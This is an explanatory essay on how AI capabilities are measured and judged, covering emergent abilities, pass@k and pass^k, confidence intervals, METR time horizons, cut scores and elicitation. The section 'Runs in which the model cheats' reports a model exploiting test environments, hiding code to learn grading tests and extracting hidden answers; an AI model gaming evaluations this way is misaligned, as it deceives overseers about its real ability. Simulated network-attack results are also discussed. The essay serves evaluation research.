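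*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers a different explanation for the flat stretch. As models grew, performance on easy questions improved at first and then got worse, while performance on hard questions did the opposite. The two trends cancelled out, which kept the average flat until performance on easy questions began to improve again.

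Partial credit also has problems. On a task that involved unscrambling words, Wu and Lo found that token edit distance first improved with model size and then levelled off. It also correlated poorly with exact match, which they thought was what people usually care about. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A software repair with one wrong token may not run at all, so exact match may be the right way to score repairs for the developer who wants working software, even if it makes progress look sudden.

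### Tipping points in training loss

If scoring methods caused all the reported jumps, smooth metrics should remove them. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Then they compared scores on twelve datasets with pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text.

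Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four datasets contained exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three larger models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of examination questions with smooth metrics. The average probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but this may only mean that the models had become less confident in wrong answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75, and no model beat that score before its loss reached the threshold.

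This is good evidence that scoring methods don't explain every flat stretch. However, the curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping. Du and colleagues describe performance as staying at the level of guessing while loss is above the threshold, then rising as loss falls further below it. A developer could use the bend to identify when a model starts to do better than guessing, but a checkpoint that scores 27 per cent on a four-option exam has passed that point and would still fail the exam by any ordinary standard.

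The 2.2 figure doesn't apply to other models either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Loss also isn't always a reliable guide to ability. Berti and colleagues cite a study in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

A graph of score against model size usually includes just one training run for each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model to find out how much the score depends on luck. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data.

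In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 copies at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The share of copies with more than 20 per cent accuracy rose much more gradually, apart from a sharp rise when the number of layers went from two to three. In a similar experiment on counting, one random seed produced a sudden jump as the models got larger, while another produced steady improvement.

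To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but the models still fell into two groups.

Training large models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers made 80 copies of an existing model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset the final layers of each to random values. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some copies stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80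 copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. The loss on the right answers also formed two groups in the 10 per cent mixture, a pattern that a single group was very unlikely to have produced, according to a statistical test.

Most of the gap in this experiment was between copies that had learned to give a valid answer and copies that had not, so it provides little evidence about whether knowledge of law or history arrives suddenly. An experiment on English grammar gives clearer evidence of a split in what the models had learned. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler, wrong one. They then tested the models on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most copies of the larger model, which had six layers, scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero. Most copies of a smaller model with three layers scored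 around 70 per cent.

The results come from small models, and nobody has trained a leading commercial model hundreds of times to see whether the same thing happens. If it does, a developer whose model fails a test can't assume that another model of the same size, trained the same way, would fail too.

Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, used results from a public leaderboard to compare 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve tests. Scores changed continuously with model size and sometimes fell as models got larger. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and above about 84 billion on the harder ones.

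Sun and Wang's study shows that sharp jumps are not typical of a large population of models, but it can't rule out jumps in individual models. They fitted smooth curves to results from models with different designs and training data. If each family of models improved abruptly at a different size, the average could still rise smoothly, as it did across seeds in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment.

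### Changes inside the network

A model's score can also stay flat while the network itself is changing. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the networks first learned the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new problems. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly began to solve the new problems with near-perfect accuracy.

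Researchers who later looked inside such networks found that parts of the general solution had formed gradually while accuracy on new problems was still flat. An evaluator who could recognise those parts would have seen progress well before the score rose. The final change can still be abrupt. In Hong and Hong's mathematical model of grokking, a network has two competing solutions, one that memorises the examples and one that applies the rule, and training eventually switches the network from the first to the second. Physicists call this kind of switch a phase transition, as when water turns to steam.

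It isn't clear how often grokking happens in large language models. It usually requires a network to keep training on a small set of examples long after it has memorised them, whereas developers rarely train a large model for long enough to memorise most of its text. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model might have fully learned some patterns, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study that produced grokking on questions that required combining several real-world facts.

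Hong and Hong looked for a phase transition in ordinary language training. They trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time and tracked the length, variety and correctness of the words it produced. Early in training, several of these measures shifted together as the output changed from fragments to recognisable words, but the loss curves showed no such break.

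The experiment suggests that a smooth loss curve can conceal a change in behaviour, but it used a single tiny model. The scoring may also have contributed to the effect, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. The p^L argument therefore applies to words as well as to sums. The researchers measured the model's output rather than examining the network, so their results are weaker evidence about its internal workings.

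Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues (2025) whose results are harder to attribute to scoring. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. If the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, learning improved sharply. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a smooth measure.

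Some researchers think that scores are the wrong way to judge whether an ability has emerged. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that researchers have called abilities such as analogical reasoning "emergent" just because a model wasn't trained for them. They would reserve the word for cases in which a network has reorganised itself so that a simpler description of its internal workings can explain what it does. On this definition, a jump in the score is neither necessary for emergence nor proof of it. Berti and colleagues find the standard useful but say that hardly anyone has applied it to the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

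The philosopher Vladimír Havlík also emphasizes internal change. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that language models have genuinely emergent properties, like other complex systems in physics and biology, because their abilities come from the interaction of many simple parts. This may be true of neural networks in general, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide which abilities arrive suddenly.

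Several abilities may also depend on one underlying skill. Berti and colleagues report experiments in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks without putting worked examples in the prompt. The models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed new abilities came from models getting better at learning from examples in the prompt. Later models can do much more without examples, but the study shows that when an ability appears can depend on how testers elicit it.

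### Closely spaced measurements and forecasts

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that large jumps are rare when measurements are closely spaced. GPT-3's arithmetic performance jumped between the two largest models, but the largest had more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest, so a steady climb between those sizes would have produced the same two results. Du and colleagues tested dozens of checkpoints from each of their larger models and found that performance climbed gradually after the flat stretch.

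The same thing happens with the developer's checkpoints if p rises evenly. A developer who tested only checkpoints 700 and 990 would see the exact-match score jump from 3 to 90 per cent. Testing every checkpoint would show that the score never rises by more than about one percentage point between one checkpoint and the next. But testing at closer intervals won't always remove a jump. Zhao and colleagues could not test a model with two and a half layers, and in grokking the improvement is fast compared with the long wait before it.

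A gradual change can still surprise people if they don't know when it will start or how fast it will happen. One test in Wei and colleagues' collection asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be responsible. A later Google model with the same general design and 540 billion parameters scored above chance. Testing more model sizes in between might have shown a gradual rise, but the explanation that blamed the design would still have been wrong.

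A smooth trend in p doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the exact-match score either. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get each token right 95 per cent of the time, give or take two percentage points. The exact-match score on ten-token answers could then be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. Wu and Lo use their finding about the two opposing trends to propose a forecasting method that separates easy questions from hard ones. They report that it can predict both where scores begin to rise sharply and how well models do beyond that point, but they advise against relying on any single method.

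Much of the disagreement about emergence comes from researchers asking different questions about what is sudden:

| What might be sudden? | Main evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Wei and colleagues; Schaeffer and colleagues; Du and colleagues; Sun and Wang | Scoring explains many steep rises, but some flat stretches survive smooth metrics |
| The mechanism inside the model | Grokking; Hong and Hong, indirectly | Internal change can begin before the score moves; few researchers have checked this for abilities of large models |
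| The outcome of a training run | Zhao and colleagues | Small models can split into successes and failures, while the chance of success rises more gradually |
| The result compared with a forecast | Wei and colleagues; Wu and Lo | Even smooth improvement can be hard to predict |

A developer could say definitively which checkpoint was the first that can repair software only if the success rate jumped sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Grokking comes closest to such a jump. In most of the other cases, closely spaced tests would show only when the success rate started to rise and how quickly it grew.

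## How do evaluators turn a success rate into a verdict?

Success rates rarely jump, so evaluators have to choose where to draw the line between "cannot" and "can". A developer whose checkpoint solves 30 per cent of the test tasks must decide how many successes in how many attempts are enough, what rate to require, and how far to trust a limited test.

### One success or several in a row

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator who requires at least one success in ten attempts will pass the checkpoint with a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. If the evaluator instead requires it to succeed on all three of three attempts, the probability of passing falls to 0.3^3, or 2.7 per cent.

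Evaluators use two measures when a model attempts a task several times. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed, is p^k. When k is 1, both equal p.

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in jobs such as customer service. An airline that lets an agent change bookings needs it to get the same request right every time. Pass@k is better suited to tasks where solutions can be checked reliably. If a developer can run a project's tests on ten candidate repairs and keep one that works, the failed repairs waste little more than computing time.

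Brooker (2026) objects that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving", because with enough attempts almost anything looks good. A die rolled ten times, for example, has an 84 per cent chance of showing at least one six. People who use an agent ten times and get one good result usually conclude that it doesn't work. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks that have a reliable check and don't involve a person in each attempt.

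Neither formula works on an average score if tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One agent had an average success rate of 34.4 per cent. If it had that chance of success on every task, pass@5 would be 88 per cent and pass^5 would be 0.5 per cent. The actual figures were 52.9 and 15.5 per cent. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so retrying helped less, and all five attempts succeeded more often, than the formulas predict.

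In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) calculate each measure separately for each task and then average the results. They also explain how to estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed, from a limited number of runs. If three of ten runs succeed, an evaluator might estimate pass^3 as 0.3^3, or 2.7 per cent, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. There are 120 ways to choose three different runs from ten, and only one contains all three successes, so the unbiased estimate is 1 in 120, or 0.8 per cent.

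The choice of rule can even affect whether a model seems to have gained an ability during training. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, on about 500 tasks in five areas of business. The further training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the area. But the two versions' pass@5 scores didn't differ significantly, and their pass@20 scores were almost the same, probably because the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. The training would therefore seem to have added new abilities if an evaluator required success on the first attempt, but hardly any if the evaluator allowed twenty attempts.

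### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

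Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses the uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated experiments. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The checkpoint would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of 3 or more successes if its true rate were 7 per cent, and about the same chance of 3 or fewer if its true rate were 65 per cent.

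| Result | Rates compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | about 7 to 65 per cent |
| 30 successes in 100 | about 21 to 40 per cent |
| 6 successes in 10 | about 26 to 88 per cent |
| No successes in 10 | up to about 26 per cent |
| No successes in 60 | up to about 5 per cent |

(The last two rows give only an upper limit, because a rate can't be below zero.)

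The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap a great deal. If their 9 successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would have occurred about 37 per cent of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI also had results from a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had never finished.

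A run of failures can't prove that a model's success rate is zero. A checkpoint that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5 per cent of the time. A checkpoint with a 5 per cent success rate would fail sixty in a row about as often. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 consecutive failures. This matters because even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

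AISI also reported that the older Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but three completions against none is weak evidence of a difference. If the three successes had been distributed at random across the two models' attempts, one model would have had all of them about 21 per cent of the time. The average number of steps uses information from every attempt, including the failures, so it can show progress before any model completes the attack.

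An average of 22 steps doesn't show whether a model can take over the network, because a model that always got stuck at step 22 would have the same average as Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of its ten attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged only about 18.

Small gains on individual steps can also produce large gains in completion, as with exact-match scoring. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 per cent of the time would finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time would finish 60 per cent. Full completions are the measure to use for judging whether an attacker could seize a network like this one, but results on individual steps are more useful for forecasting the next model.

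AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. A few complete attacks are enough to support the claim that the model can carry out such attacks, but not that it can do so reliably. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder, so an evaluator who gives the model ten independent attempts may overestimate its chance of success.

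### More runs or more tasks

Repeating the same simulated attack gives a better estimate of how often a model can complete that attack, but it provides little evidence about other networks. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of uncertainty. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each one N times, the variance of the average score (its standard error squared) is

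(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and q measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

In one simulated example, a model attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48 per cent of the 400 runs. An evaluator who treated the runs as 400 separate tasks would calculate a 95 per cent interval of about 43 to 53 per cent. The interval widens to about 34 to 63 per cent when the calculation accounts for there being only 20 tasks.

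A success rate can also be unreliable if each task is run only once. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the 500 tasks. Scores still varied when they set the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it choose the same words every time. If a model's score rises from 31 to 33 per cent after a developer changes it, the rise may be due to luck.

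Intervals also allow a third verdict, "undecided", besides "can" and "cannot". Suppose the developer requires a success rate of 75 per cent. A checkpoint that solves 45 per cent of 200 randomly chosen tasks has an interval of about 38 to 52 per cent, so the developer can conclude that it doesn't meet the standard. A checkpoint that solves 80 per cent has an interval of about 74 to 85 per cent. It probably meets the standard, but its lower limit is just under 75, so a developer who insists on this level of confidence should run more tasks before concluding that it does.

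### Time horizons and the choice of a cut

Evaluators also have to choose the success rate they require, and the choice can greatly change the verdict. An example is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes.

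METR first estimates how long people need for each of its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then tests a model on each task several times and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

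where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the capability formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 2, it is half the 50 per cent horizon. A flatter curve, which has a smaller β, widens the gap between the two horizons.

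METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. In its announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR explained that the model did unusually well on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, and success rates of 71 per cent on one-hour tasks and 43 per cent on eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.5 would therefore count as able to do one-hour software tasks under a 50 per cent threshold but not under an 80 per cent one.

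The choice of threshold even affects which model looks better. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, well below that of Opus 4.5, but its 80 per cent horizon of 32 minutes was slightly above Opus 4.5's. The choice matters much less for measuring the rate of progress, because METR finds similar growth over time at both levels.

These figures are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. That set included 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more. METR had measured human completion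 times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

The curve can mislead because it has only two adjustable numbers, which lets results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. As a test, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but it made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

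Even a precise horizon wouldn't show which tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The model could therefore be reliable for one customer and useless for another, depending on which of these tasks their work resembled.

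Some work needs much higher reliability than either horizon measures. The METR author mentions tasks that are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Estimating a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, and far fewer than 1 per cent of them would have to contain errors. If faulty tasks kept every model's score below 99 per cent, even a perfect model would have a 99 per cent horizon of zero.

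Evaluators also have difficulty when a model is too good for the test. AISI, which calculates 80 per cent horizons for cybersecurity tasks, found that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. Because the test included nothing longer, AISI couldn't estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 80 per cent.

### Runs in which the model cheats

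All these calculations assume evaluators know which runs succeeded. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

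METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

If evaluators count cheating as failure, a customer can see from the success rate how often the model completes the work within the rules. But the rate may understate the model's capability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Evaluators who count cheating as success credit the model with software skills it may not have shown, although finding and exploiting a bug is also a skill.

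Excluding the cheating runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to count only genuine attempts, and it has the weakness they warned about. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Better statistics would not have resolved the difference between the figures, because evaluators first have to decide what they want the horizon to measure.

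### Cut scores in educational testing

Some tests award partial credit, so evaluators need a cut score for each run as well as a required success rate. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, scores each run from 0 to 1 and counts 0.75 as a pass. Moving the cut anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models by pass^3. The correlation with the original ranking (1 means identical) stayed at 0.89 or higher in that range but fell to 0.74 at a cut of 0.90. A stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing the best model, but it doesn't show that 0.75 is good enough for any particular job.

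Organisations that run school and licensing examinations have worked on this problem for decades and call it standard setting. One widely used method is named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is that expert's cut score, or pass mark, and the panel's cut score is the average of these sums.

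Suppose two programmers use this method on five repair tasks. The first estimates that a barely adequate programmer would have a 95, 90, 80, 60 and 40 per cent chance of solving them, which adds up to an expected 3.65 tasks solved. The second estimates 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, which adds up to 2.9. The average of the two totals is 3.275 out of 5, or 65.5 per cent. If these five tasks were typical of the developer's 200, the cut score would be 131.

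In the contrasting-groups method, people who know the work of real candidates sort them into those who are competent and those who are not, without looking at their test scores. Both groups then take the test, and the evaluator looks for the score that best separates them.

For example, a company might try 55 models on its own software projects and ask the engineers which ones did adequate work:

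| Test score | Adequate | Inadequate | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 per cent | 0 | 10 | 0 per cent |
| 40 to 54 per cent | 2 | 8 | 20 per cent |
| 55 to 69 per cent | 6 | 6 | 50 per cent |
| 70 to 84 per cent | 9 | 3 | 75 per cent |
| 85 per cent or more | 11 | 0 | 100 per cent |

A model that scores between 55 and 69 per cent has an even chance of being adequate, so the company might set its cut score at about 62 per cent. If bad repairs would be very expensive, it might choose 85 per cent.

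Both methods have well-known problems. Experts using the Angoff method often struggle to imagine the borderline candidate, and they tend to overestimate success on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. In 1993, a panel of the US National Academy of Education called the method fundamentally flawed after reviewing its use in national school tests, though other specialists disputed this. Experts usually discuss and revise their estimates over several rounds, which brings the estimates closer together but doesn't prove that they are right.

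The contrasting-groups method relies on people sorting the candidates correctly, and they may be influenced by qualities unrelated to the skill. The cut score also depends on which candidates are included. If the company had tried twice as many inadequate models with the same spread of scores, only a third of the models scoring between 55 and 69 per cent would have been adequate, and the cut score would have moved above 70.

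Different methods, and even different panels using the same method, often produce different cut scores for the same examination. The educational researcher Gene Glass argued in 1978 that all such cut scores are arbitrary. His critics replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious, as long as the people who set it know the subject and explain their reasons.

These methods are also harder to apply to AI models, because an Angoff panel relies on its experience of human candidates, who rarely solve the hardest questions and fail the easiest. AISI notes that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore reach 131 repairs and still fail at simple work that the panel assumed anyone with that score could do. Setting separate cut scores for different kinds of fault would help.

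Some evaluators borrow the pass mark of a human examination. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), for example, compared several models' scores with the pass mark for professional certificates in privacy and AI governance. The weakness of this method is that a human who passes usually has related skills the examination doesn't test, such as noticing when a client has left out an important fact, but a model with the same score may not.

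The contrasting-groups method avoids this assumption because it compares test scores with actual work by AI models. A company can also try many models on the same project, which would be impractical with people. But models that share a design and training data are not independent candidates, and a hundred checkpoints from one training run may provide little more information than a few. For dangerous capabilities, there may be no suitable groups, because nobody can ethically sort models by how much they have helped real attackers.

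Evaluators can also compare a model with one that people already know. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, acknowledges that there was too little evidence to set a percentage of unsafe answers for each grade. One of its proposals is to use a reference model. If that model gives unsafe answers 20 per cent of the time and a new one does so 25 per cent of the time, the new one is 1.25 times as unsafe. The same approach would work for capabilities, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether the reference model was good enough.

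Evaluators can adopt some of the procedure even if they can't reuse the numbers. They can write down what a barely adequate performance looks like, ask several experts to set the cut score independently, and publish how much the experts disagreed. They can also settle the standard before they see the results. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend agreeing on thresholds for dangerous capabilities while designing the test. They think a good threshold should be convenient to measure, closely connected to the danger, and clear enough that experts looking at the results can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

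### Testing many checkpoints

A fixed cut score offers little protection against a lucky pass if the developer tests checkpoint after checkpoint and reports the first one to pass. Suppose the developer requires 75 per cent on a 200-task test. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 70 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 20 such checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four.

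Repeated testing can produce an early pass by luck even when the success rate is rising. In the series of 1,000 checkpoints, the true rate first reaches the 75 per cent threshold at checkpoint 750. A developer who tested every checkpoint in order, with 200 new tasks each time, would usually see the first pass a little before checkpoint 700, when the true rate was still below 70 per cent. Reusing the same tasks would make the results less independent and so reduce the number of lucky passes, but if those tasks happened to be easy, every checkpoint's score would be too high.

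The simplest remedy is to retest the first passing checkpoint on new tasks and base the verdict only on the second result. The developer can also choose in advance which checkpoints to test, then publish all the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has a template in which developers state which versions of the model they tested, whether the main score comes from the final version or the highest-scoring one, how uncertain that score is, and how many full runs of the test it is based on.

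When passing a test would lead to restrictions on a model, a developer has an incentive to report a checkpoint that failed and leave out a later one that passed. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint shows why the version matters. According to AISI, later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what leading models can do, so a verdict on one checkpoint may not apply to the version the developer releases.

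## What does failing or passing a test show?

Suppose the developer has set a cut score of 75 per cent and run enough repair tasks to trust the results. The third checkpoint fails with 45 per cent, and the fourth passes with 80. These scores measure how often each checkpoint completes the test's tasks under these conditions, but they don't yet show that the third can't repair software or that the fourth can.

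### Why a success usually counts for more than a failure

Genuinely completing a task shows that a model can do it under the test's conditions, while a failure shows only that this attempt, with this prompt, scaffold and computing budget, didn't work.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. If the task is translating single French words into English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. An evaluator can prove that a model possesses a capability by finding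 one reasonable prompt that works, but to prove that it doesn't, they would have to show that no such prompt exists.

The strength of this asymmetry depends on the test. Let e be the probability that a model with the ability passes, and f the probability that a model without it passes. If the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that it has the ability is e/(e + f) after a pass and (1 − e)/((1 − e) + (1 − f)) after a failure.

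| Chance that an able model passes (e) | Chance that an unable model passes (f) | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |

When f is zero, a pass is conclusive however poor the elicitation was, but a failure leaves a lot of doubt unless e is close to 100 per cent. If models without the ability sometimes pass, a pass can be weaker evidence than a failure, as in the third row. Evaluators therefore need to estimate, at least roughly, how often their methods miss an ability and how often models without it pass.

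### Larger budgets and better scaffolds

Models pass many tests they had failed when evaluators let them use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of one set of cybersecurity tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and that some tasks needed 50 million. On software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

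The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80 per cent time horizon on cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. Claude Mythos Preview's score, for example, was still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

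More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. The developer's third checkpoint can run code, so a larger budget might well raise its score.

Scaffolds can matter just as much. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The first is just short of the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic estimates would take a human expert about 8 hours, and the second exceeds the 300-fold speedup that it estimates would take about 40 hours. Anthropic took the gap between the two results as a sign that the available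 tools were limiting performance more than the model itself was.

An even larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two best scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

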